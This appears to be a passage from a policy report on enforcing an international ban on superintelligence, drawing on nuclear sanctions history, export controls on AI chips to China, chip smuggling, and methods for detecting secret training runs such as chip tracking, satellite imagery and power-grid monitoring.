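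Miller therefore compared the two periods. If the threat of sanctions mattered, countries that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start a weapons programme after the law changed, while other countries should have changed little. He measured dependence by factors such as trade, aid and the presence of American troops. The results fitted the prediction. Since the late 1970s, only governments that were relatively insulated from American pressure have started nuclear weapons programmes. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

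The same laws did little to stop programmes that were already under way. Sanctions ended only three of 22 in Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which contains four scholars' reviews of the book and Miller's reply. A government that starts a programme knowing the likely penalty has usually decided that the bomb is worth it. Miller expects sanctions to change a government's mind only if it thought they would never come, or if they hurt more than it expected, for example because many countries join in.

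### Four governments that wanted the bomb

| Country | What Washington could withhold | Did it expect sanctions when it started? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Military protection and loans for reactors | No | Cancelled its reprocessing plant in 1976 |
| Taiwan | Military support, trade and reactor fuel | No | Gave way in the 1970s, resumed in secret, and stopped in 1988 |
| Pakistan | Military and economic aid | Not at first | Could build a bomb by the late 1980s |
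| North Korea | Very little | Yes | Tested a bomb in 2006 |

South Korea and Taiwan started secret programmes when they feared that the United States was losing interest in defending them. South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 American officials warned that they might hold back loans for a power reactor and reconsider the security relationship, and South Korea soon cancelled the order. Neither country had expected this kind of pressure, because both had started before Congress changed the law.

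American pressure worked less straightforwardly on Taiwan, which promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing work and accepted further American restrictions in 1977, but later resumed the work in secret. The programme ended only after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988. The United States had enough leverage to close the programme both times, but could not use it in between because it did not know enough about the secret work.

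Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India. The United States cut off aid twice in the late 1970s, the second time because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. *Confrontation and Retreat* (Hathaway, 2000) records that Pakistan received American aid from 1982 to 1990 because presidents waived the Symington Amendment. Pakistan could build a bomb by the time the aid stopped in 1990.

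The United States therefore kept a supposedly automatic penalty only until it wanted something else more. Pressure from farmers also weakened one in 1998, when Congress softened the Glenn Amendment after India and Pakistan tested nuclear bombs. The amendment would have blocked American farm exports to both countries. Companies that sell AI chips or cloud computing would have similar reasons to lobby for exceptions.

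North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose, and China kept the North Korean economy going when others imposed sanctions. The longest interruption to North Korea's plutonium production lasted about eight years and followed a 1994 agreement to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret.

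### How far to trust the finding

The reviewers in the roundtable mostly accept that American sanctions discouraged new nuclear programmes, but question how much credit the sanctions deserve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s, just before the American laws. Matthew Fuhrmann and Julia Macdonald point out that this timing makes the effects hard to separate.

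Miller gives fairly good reasons to doubt that the treaty or the exporters' controls fully explain the change. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was not enough by itself. The exporters' controls applied to America's friends and enemies alike, so they do not explain why only its friends stopped launching new programmes.

It is harder to know what these governments were thinking. Macdonald notes that Miller often judges whether a threat was believable by whether the target obeyed it. Taiwan, for example, might have believed the American threats and continued its weapons work anyway, because it expected the United States to abandon it regardless or because it thought it could keep the work secret. Miller agrees that more evidence from inside these governments would help.

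Countries that depend on the United States usually also have its protection, which gives them less need of their own bomb. Washington can threaten to withdraw its troops from South Korea, for example, but those troops also make an invasion less likely. The change after 1976 suggests that protection is not the whole explanation, since many dependent countries already had it. Even so, a threat of sanctions alone might work less well on a country that the sanctioning states do not defend.

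Jayita Sarkar objects that the United States made too many exceptions to its policy, including for India and Pakistan, for it to be called consistent. Miller replies that the country still threatened and punished proliferators, including allies, much more often than it had before 1964. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, thinks rewards should work under the same conditions as penalties, provided they are generous and the target gets them only if it complies. In his view, offers to Pakistan failed because Pakistan expected the rewards either way. Miller agrees that something more valuable, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have persuaded Pakistan.

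Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, worries that American sanctions are losing their force because countries are learning to get round them and to rely less on the dollar. Rivalry between the great powers also makes UN sanctions harder to agree. And the United States has a poor record of restoring normal trade when a country gives in, most obviously with Iran. Miller (2019) suggested that governments could offer export credits and guarantees so that a country that complied would see the benefits quickly.

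### Denying the technology instead

Export controls can work even if the target never changes its mind. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from about 1950 to 1994. In EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner gives CoCom as an example of economic pressure with no real demand attached. The Soviet Union could not end the controls by complying, because its enemies did not want it to have the technology.

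Through CoCom, most NATO members and Japan agreed on lists of restricted weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception. Any of them could veto the sale, but the veto worked only if the seller was honest about what it was selling.

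In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the controllers. The paperwork falsely described the machines as simpler ones that CoCom allowed. In 1985 a former employee of the trading company that had helped arrange the deal reported it to CoCom. The Japanese trade ministry at first believed Toshiba Machine's denials, and the scandal did not become public until 1987. Congress then barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from selling to the United States for three years.

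Some American officials thought regaining the lost advantage in detecting submarines would cost tens of billions of dollars. That estimate was probably too high, because Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived, partly because of what the Soviets learned from an American spy ring. But a single dishonest sale still defeated years of controls on that technology, and punishing the companies afterwards did not get the machines back.

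It is difficult to say how much CoCom delayed the Soviet bloc overall. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and Soviet-bloc copies went into production in the early 1970s, a lag of roughly seven years. But some of that lag came from the Soviet economy's difficulty in turning research into reliable products, while espionage shortened it by giving Soviet engineers designs to copy, so the lag is only a rough measure of what the controls achieved. If controls could delay a superintelligence project by even half as long, governments would have useful time to negotiate. However, stolen model files would be much easier to use than stolen computer designs, because engineers who had the designs still needed to build a factory.

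Four groups of exporting states now coordinate controls on nuclear technology, chemical and biological materials, missiles, and conventional arms and related goods. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, reported in 2026 that they are under strain. All four need consensus to act, and Russia, which belongs to three of them, has been using its veto to keep new items off their control lists. The United States has bargained over its export controls in trade talks with China, and in 2025 it reportedly restricted its officials' travel to meetings of the group on conventional arms. China has answered American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals.

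Bargaining away export controls is especially damaging for a declaration against superintelligence. If Washington offered to sell restricted AI hardware in return for better trade terms, Beijing could conclude that the controls were more about commerce than danger. The export-control groups still have some use, because members have discussed new controls on chips and quantum computers there and then adopted them nationally. But a ban on superintelligence would need a new arrangement, or one that Russia could not block.

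### Punishment without a veto

The United States tried to solve the problem of vetoes at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors. Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, which no permanent member of the UN Security Council could escape by using its veto. The United States would give up its atomic bombs only once the system was working.

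The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order, banning atomic weapons and destroying existing bombs before introducing controls. It also refused to give up its veto. Most members of the United Nations were then friendly to the United States, so Soviet leaders could expect an American-led majority to decide whether they had broken the rules and how to punish them. They had little reason to think that complying would protect them. Stalin was already trying to build a bomb, so he might have rejected a fairer plan too.

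Unlike the Baruch Plan, the MIRI draft gives the United States and China vetoes, which makes it easier for them to join. Baruch's version would have been stronger on paper, but the Soviet Union, the country it was mainly meant to restrain, would not accept it.

### Who would give in over superintelligence

The nuclear evidence suggests that the threat of sanctions could deter countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain, which rely on the United States for protection and need foreign chips for large AI projects. If Washington renounced superintelligence and announced clear penalties in advance, most of these countries would probably not start their own projects. Miller's findings suggest that the law should come early and leave little room for waivers, because the threat works best before a government has committed to a project. The main danger is that Washington would ignore a useful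 partner's project, as it did with Pakistan's nuclear programme.

Russia, Iran and North Korea have less to lose because they are already under heavy sanctions. Denying them chips is more promising than threatening them, at least while a superintelligence project needs large numbers of advanced chips. They might still smuggle some in, or copy a model that someone else has trained.

China would be a much harder target. It does not rely on the United States for protection, and it can retaliate through its control of critical minerals. Hufbauer writes in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* that Western sanctions did not sway the Soviet Union, China or modern Russia. Sanctions might still influence Beijing if it has not yet decided to build superintelligence, and the scarcity of public evidence that China is racing to build it suggests that it has not. After such a decision, its programme would be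 more like the 22 already under way in Miller's data, of which 19 survived sanctions.

Sanctions that succeed take an average of 4.4 years, according to Hufbauer. If algorithms improve at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a project would by then need less than a hundredth as many chips. Hufbauer recommends imposing the harshest measures at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to adjust and to rally support at home. The MIRI draft and the middle-power plan both start with milder steps, which are easier to impose but probably less effective.

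There is little precedent for sanctions against the United States over a technology it badly wants. In nearly all of Hufbauer's cases, the country imposing sanctions was much larger than its target. Here the target would be the world's largest economy, and many of the countries best placed to withhold supplies depend on it for their defence. Because the United States is a democracy, voters and companies hurt by the sanctions might push for a change of policy, but they might also demand retaliation.

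The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own nuclear weapons, so sanctions only had to restrain other countries. As Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued, the two powers cooperated to keep those countries from getting the weapons. Each accepted limits on its friends because the other did the same. If Washington and Beijing both gave up superintelligence, they could put similar pressure on everyone else, and few countries could build it without help from one of them. But sanctions would put only weak pressure on either of them to join that agreement. If one stayed out, countries the other had sanctioned could turn to it for chips and protection, much as North Korea relied on China.

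## What the controls on AI chips have shown

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. These export controls are the closest case to economic pressure on a superintelligence project, but unlike the sanctions that a declaration would threaten, they are meant to keep the United States ahead. Washington has never offered to limit its own AI in return. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as one half of a strategy, the other being to build more compute at home. The controls come with no demand, so China, like the Soviet Union under CoCom, cannot end them by complying. They are good evidence of how well Washington can deny chips to a peer, and at what cost, but they provide little evidence of whether Beijing would match American restraint.

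American officials are open about the purpose of the controls. In a November 2026 press release, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, calls the restricted hardware "super intelligence" chips and describes the United States as the global leader in that technology (BIS, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December that neither losing the AI race nor sitting it out was an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

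### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to cover those chips too | Nvidia designed the H20, which was weaker still |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models | The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule |
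| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Sales stopped and smuggling grew |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Beijing restricted imports |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power | Beijing let in only a small number |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use of chips by Chinese companies, and sales to five more countries | Nvidia had just stopped shipping the H200 to China |

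Both reversals in 2025 were part of wider bargaining. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to talks over Chinese rare earths. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Washington also took a 25 percent tariff on the H200s as they passed through the United States to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

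Few of the chips reached their buyers. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing began approving deliveries case by case in August, but companies had to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong without Chinese permission to cross the border. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

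The rule of 19 November 2026 closes a legal route by which Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia, as long as the chips' owner did not have its headquarters in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of processing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one data centre or a linked group. On Scher and colleagues' figures, that many chips could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about two weeks. This limit is acceptable in a rule meant to preserve a lead, but it would be too high for a ban on superintelligence modelled on the MIRI draft.

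The same rule requires licences for most sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports of quick effects: Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. The paper also identifies a remaining gap, since Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

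### How restricted chips still reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, or about a third of the country's total compute. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the amounts they seemed to handle. The two methods gave central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000, with a combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

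Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz). The gap alone is weak evidence, because countries' trade figures seldom match. China records where goods were made, while other countries may record only the next stop. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found further routes in Chinese government records, including purchases by universities.

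The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit in late 2025 in which Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that even if all 50,000 were found, smuggled and rented chips would still probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland legally by then.

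Huang had long said that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*) and said that the company cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). Huang had known since 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, but Nvidia kept selling to it until June 2025. Senators are also examining the government's role, and the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

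Huang's two claims are compatible, because a company can obey the rules and still sell to a buyer who passes the checks and later breaks the law. But a seller that profits from each order has little reason to ask why an obscure firm needs thousands of chips. The new limit on rented compute still depends on what the seller knows. The licences for the five extra countries should be harder to evade because they apply regardless of what the seller knows.

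Penalties have not made up for weak detection. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of the smuggling has been detected. If the authorities punished every smuggler they detected and no innocent people, the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain to deter a smuggler. American courts cannot reach most of the buyers, and selling the chips inside China is legal. Smuggled chips could also undermine a later agreement, because they leave few records for inspectors to follow.

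### Whether the controls bought time

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The gap in compute is much larger. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, cites a RAND estimate that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China.

A rough calculation shows how the gap in compute might relate to the lag in ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute could therefore match what the rival had achieved seven months to two years earlier. This assumes that both have the same algorithms and devote the same share of their compute to their largest models. The controls account for only part of the tenfold gap, since American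 companies would have spent more anyway. They probably added months to the American lead, which is useful for staying ahead but a short time for negotiating a treaty.

Supporters of the controls can point to the trouble Chinese companies take to get round them. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. WireScreen counts 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips. Huawei's best AI chip is roughly comparable to the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and American officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 into China that year.

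Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Domestic companies made 41 percent of the chips in AI servers shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia's share fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent (Mills, 2026, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*). Because the Chinese chips are weaker, their share of the computing power is smaller than their share of the market. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so some of the shift would have happened without American pressure.

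The strongest evidence for the critics is that Beijing held back Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, which Washington had approved for sale, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. This makes sense if Chinese leaders expect American permission to be temporary and want their companies to stop relying on it. It also fits the first reading, since China would not need to force its companies to buy domestic chips if it could already match Nvidia. The controls seem to have slowed China for now while increasing its determination to do without American chips, so the leverage they provide is likely to shrink.

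### China's answer

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for, among other things, the strong magnets in cars, missiles and industrial machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for several days in May.

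In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which added five more metals and covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Companies would have needed case-by-case approval to use the materials for advanced chips. The United States had just extended its trade blacklist to firms at least half-owned by blacklisted companies. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its new rule for a year.

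China could retaliate in a way that Pakistan and Taiwan could not when the United States put pressure on their nuclear programmes. Its retaliation also worked faster than the American chip controls, which take years to reach their full effect. A car factory stops when it runs out of magnets, and China's response hurt American companies and their workers within two months.

China might not win every such contest. Other countries can open mines and refineries, though this takes years, and a government that believed its survival was at stake might accept the closure of car factories. But in 2025 the American government did not believe its survival was at stake, and it gave up a new control to restore the supply of rare earths. A threat to sanction China over superintelligence would be more believable if the United States and its allies first stockpiled the materials China could withhold.

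### Controls on a model

On 12 June 2026, the U.S. government barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, the company said it had to disable both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns, according to Brittany Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

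The order lasted 18 days and cut off every user at once, which four years of chip controls could not do. It worked because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls. Barnett notes that the files of the largest openly released models take up only about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. No government can recall them once people have copied them.

The episode is better evidence about the promise in a declaration against superintelligence than about the threat. It shows that an American government can halt a leading company's product very quickly, so a domestic ban need not be merely symbolic. The order also ended quickly, which is less reassuring. Foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model overnight, which gives their governments a reason to support rival developers. When BIS abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November, it also removed the rule's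 export category for AI models.

### What the reversals do to later threats

Penalties deter a rival less if it expects Washington to trade them away. When the gain from a covert project is twice the penalty, deterrence under the compliance inequality requires a 67 percent chance that others will catch and stop the project. If inspectors would find 80 percent of such projects, the penalty should deter the rival. But if the rival thinks Washington will drop one case in four for a trade deal, the chance falls to 60 percent and cheating becomes worthwhile.

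Banning chips that were previously allowed weakens the assurance that those who follow the rules won't be punished. Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China in March 2025, could not in April, and could again in July. A Chinese company that had planned around permitted chips would have suffered without breaking any rule.

This may matter less than it seems. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards tighter controls since 2022, though an uneven one. If Daryl Press is right that leaders judge threats by power and interests, Beijing would not assume that a government willing to bargain over Nvidia's sales would also bargain over its own survival. But Washington has always described the chip controls as a matter of national security, so if it took a fee for exceptions to them, it would have to explain why a red line on superintelligence was different.

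Writing the penalties into law would make them harder to trade away. Scott's committee seems ready to do this, since Scott wants chip exports to China blocked permanently. But if the president could not waive the penalties, it would also be harder to promise relief from them.

### Whether relief could reward restraint

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes enforcing a ban on superintelligence with export controls and sanctions, much as Leahy and Alfour do. The United States already uses most of these tools against China. If it renounced superintelligence but kept every existing control, China could reasonably conclude that the United States still aimed to stay ahead. Lifting some controls in return for China renouncing superintelligence too would give China a reason to comply that it has never had.

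The obvious problem is that chips are what a country would need to break its promise. The possible kinds of relief differ in this respect:

| Relief | Value to China | Could Washington take it back? | Help to a covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI chips | Limited while Beijing restricts imports | No, once they arrive | High |
| Rented compute in other countries | Useful to companies that are short of chips | Yes, almost at once | Low, if the operator checks how customers use it |
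| Advanced memory and chipmaking machines | Very high | Only by refusing parts and servicing | High, and for many years |
| Removing firms from trade blacklists | Depends on the firm | Yes | Depends on what the firm buys |

Rented compute looks like the best starting point. The supplier can switch it off after a breach, and Chinese companies already use it on a large scale. Beijing has also let its companies keep most of their licensed H200s abroad, so it may object less to offshore computing than to imports. The November rule already includes a licensing system, which could reward compliance with generous licences for data centres that admit inspectors. Better enforcement would make the offer more attractive, because companies that can smuggle the same chips gain little from relief.

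Washington's power to switch off the compute would also make Beijing reluctant to depend on it. China might therefore insist on memory or chipmaking machines, which would give it lasting independence and a greater ability to break out later. One compromise would be to start with rented compute, supply hardware only to Chinese data centres that inspectors could monitor, and allow the same inspections in American ones.

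Support in Washington for such a trade would have to come from people who worry about both China and AI itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, said at the hearing that the United States needed to rein in unlimited AI development, and she argued against letting the Chinese military use American AI technology. A declaration backed by export controls would fit both positions, but she did not suggest easing the controls if China stopped too.

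## Whether secret or rogue development could be found in time

Stopping chip sales doesn't remove the chips a rival already has, and no penalty will deter a government that expects its project to stay secret. Several researchers have recently tried to estimate how likely discovery is. Many of them work for organisations that want a treaty, such as MIRI, and would presumably like detection to be easy. Most nevertheless expect detection to get harder.

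### What a large project leaves to be seen

Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so monitors have their best chance of finding a secret project before training ends.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts (MW) of power, roughly what 125,000 American homes use. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which requires a large cooling plant. Clusters also break down often, so technicians have to stay close by. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours.

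Many people also know about such a project. Developers listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, according to a count in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). These lists probably leave out most of the people who built the data centres, supplied the parts and kept the machines running.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could look for data centres or for the chips inside them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips, partly because more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new one from the production line. Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to trace.

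*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a rough upper limit of around a million chips on the largest hidden cluster. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, and it attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

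The limit is too high to be reassuring. A million H100s could perform 10^27 operations in about two weeks, 15 times as many as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-5. But most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses whose purchases never became public, and a secret project would have to gather them without anyone noticing.

Governments could do better than Epoch AI because they can demand sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that two cooperating governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the other 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips, which could perform 10^27 operations in about seven weeks if somebody brought them together.

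Newer chips could report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the method would require much better security than chips have now.

### Looking for the buildings

Satellites can photograph sites without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find the images reliable for detecting data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because a data centre of that size has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The test was very small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But at around 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and better cameras would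 not help tell them apart.

Even the 10 MW figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A project with 10,000 H100s could match GPT-5's training run in about three months.

Teague and colleagues think a wealthy state could put a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, but only at great cost and with long delays, mainly because technicians could not easily reach the machines. Nobody has built an underwater data centre close to this size. A partly submerged one off Shanghai, which opened in May 2026, was drawing 2.3 MW that month.

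Once an underwater cluster was running, its heat would rarely show at the surface, and microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up its hum. Monitors would have a better chance of finding it during construction, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps half of them can handle power cables, and analysts can track these ships by satellite. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would be more likely to hide a cluster underground or in an ordinary industrial building than underwater.

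### Watching the power grid

With distributed training, a project could use chips at many sites instead of in one large building, with the sites working on the same model and exchanging results only occasionally. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates the hardware cost if every site stayed within the MIRI draft's limit for unregistered chips, the equivalent of sixteen H100s. Passing 10^24 operations would take $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 would take $31 million, and 10^26 would take $3.8 billion. The cost rises steeply because thousands of scattered sites work together inefficiently. The largest run would produce a model only as good as one that a single data centre could train with a fifth of the operations. Rahman extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the higher figures are uncertain.

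Satellites cannot pick out a site with sixteen chips, but an electricity company might. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that such a site would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, the same as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less power after closing time, so a constant load stands out. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, in a search for cannabis growers.

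A site is difficult to find when it shares a meter with a large customer. Parshall assumes that investigators would notice any site using at least a fifth of the power at its address, and asks how many random inspections they would need to find one that uses less. The table gives the number of inspections per year needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such site within two years. The number of sites the project would need is in brackets.

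| Size of training run | Sites of 16 chips | Sites of 128 chips | Sites of 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) |
| 10^26 operations | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) |
| 10^27 operations | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) |

American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so all of these numbers are feasible. Large sites are easy to find because few addresses use enough electricity to hide them. Small sites could be at any of about 235,000 addresses, but a large run needs many small sites, and inspectors have to find only one. If they visit a share *f* of the addresses, they miss all *S* sites with probability (1 − *f*)^*S*. With 131 sites, visiting 2.3 percent of the addresses cuts that probability to 5 percent. The smallest run is the hardest to catch because it needs only 13 sites.

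The table's figures hold only if every visit to the right address succeeds. If half fail, inspectors need twice as many visits. The simplest way to screen meters is to look for a lasting jump in monthly use. Parshall tested this by adding a simulated site to the records of 804 real ones, and the method missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites it should have caught. Correcting for these misses almost doubles the number of inspections again, raising the table's 2,649 to about 10,000.

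Hurrying would not necessarily make a project harder to catch. Parshall calculates that, at today's rate of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run with better methods would overtake it. A project that kept to this limit would leave inspectors much less time to find it, but it would need about five times as many sites as a slower project, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

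*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, the physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade. It cites a sceptic who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that controlling it would mean controlling computers everywhere. Parshall's results partly answer this objection, because spreading out a large run gives inspectors more sites to find. Rahman recommends limiting the memory at each unregistered site. By Parshall's figures, such a limit would raise the number of sixteen-chip sites needed for 10^27 operations from 1,313 to 33,838.

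The greatest weakness of grid monitoring is that it depends on trustworthy meters. Parshall's study covers the United States and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A foreign government controls its own electricity records, so inspectors could use the method there only if that government let them check the meters.

### Relying on people to talk

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement, any of which might eventually be enough by itself. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These still need years of development, and a determined state could probably get around today's versions. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. Governments could start using these almost immediately, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

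A secret project is much more likely to leak if many people know about it. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of giving it away, a project with 300 people would have a 95 percent chance of leaking, compared with 26 percent for one with 30 people. Each person's chance of giving it away could be much lower in a police state, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests.

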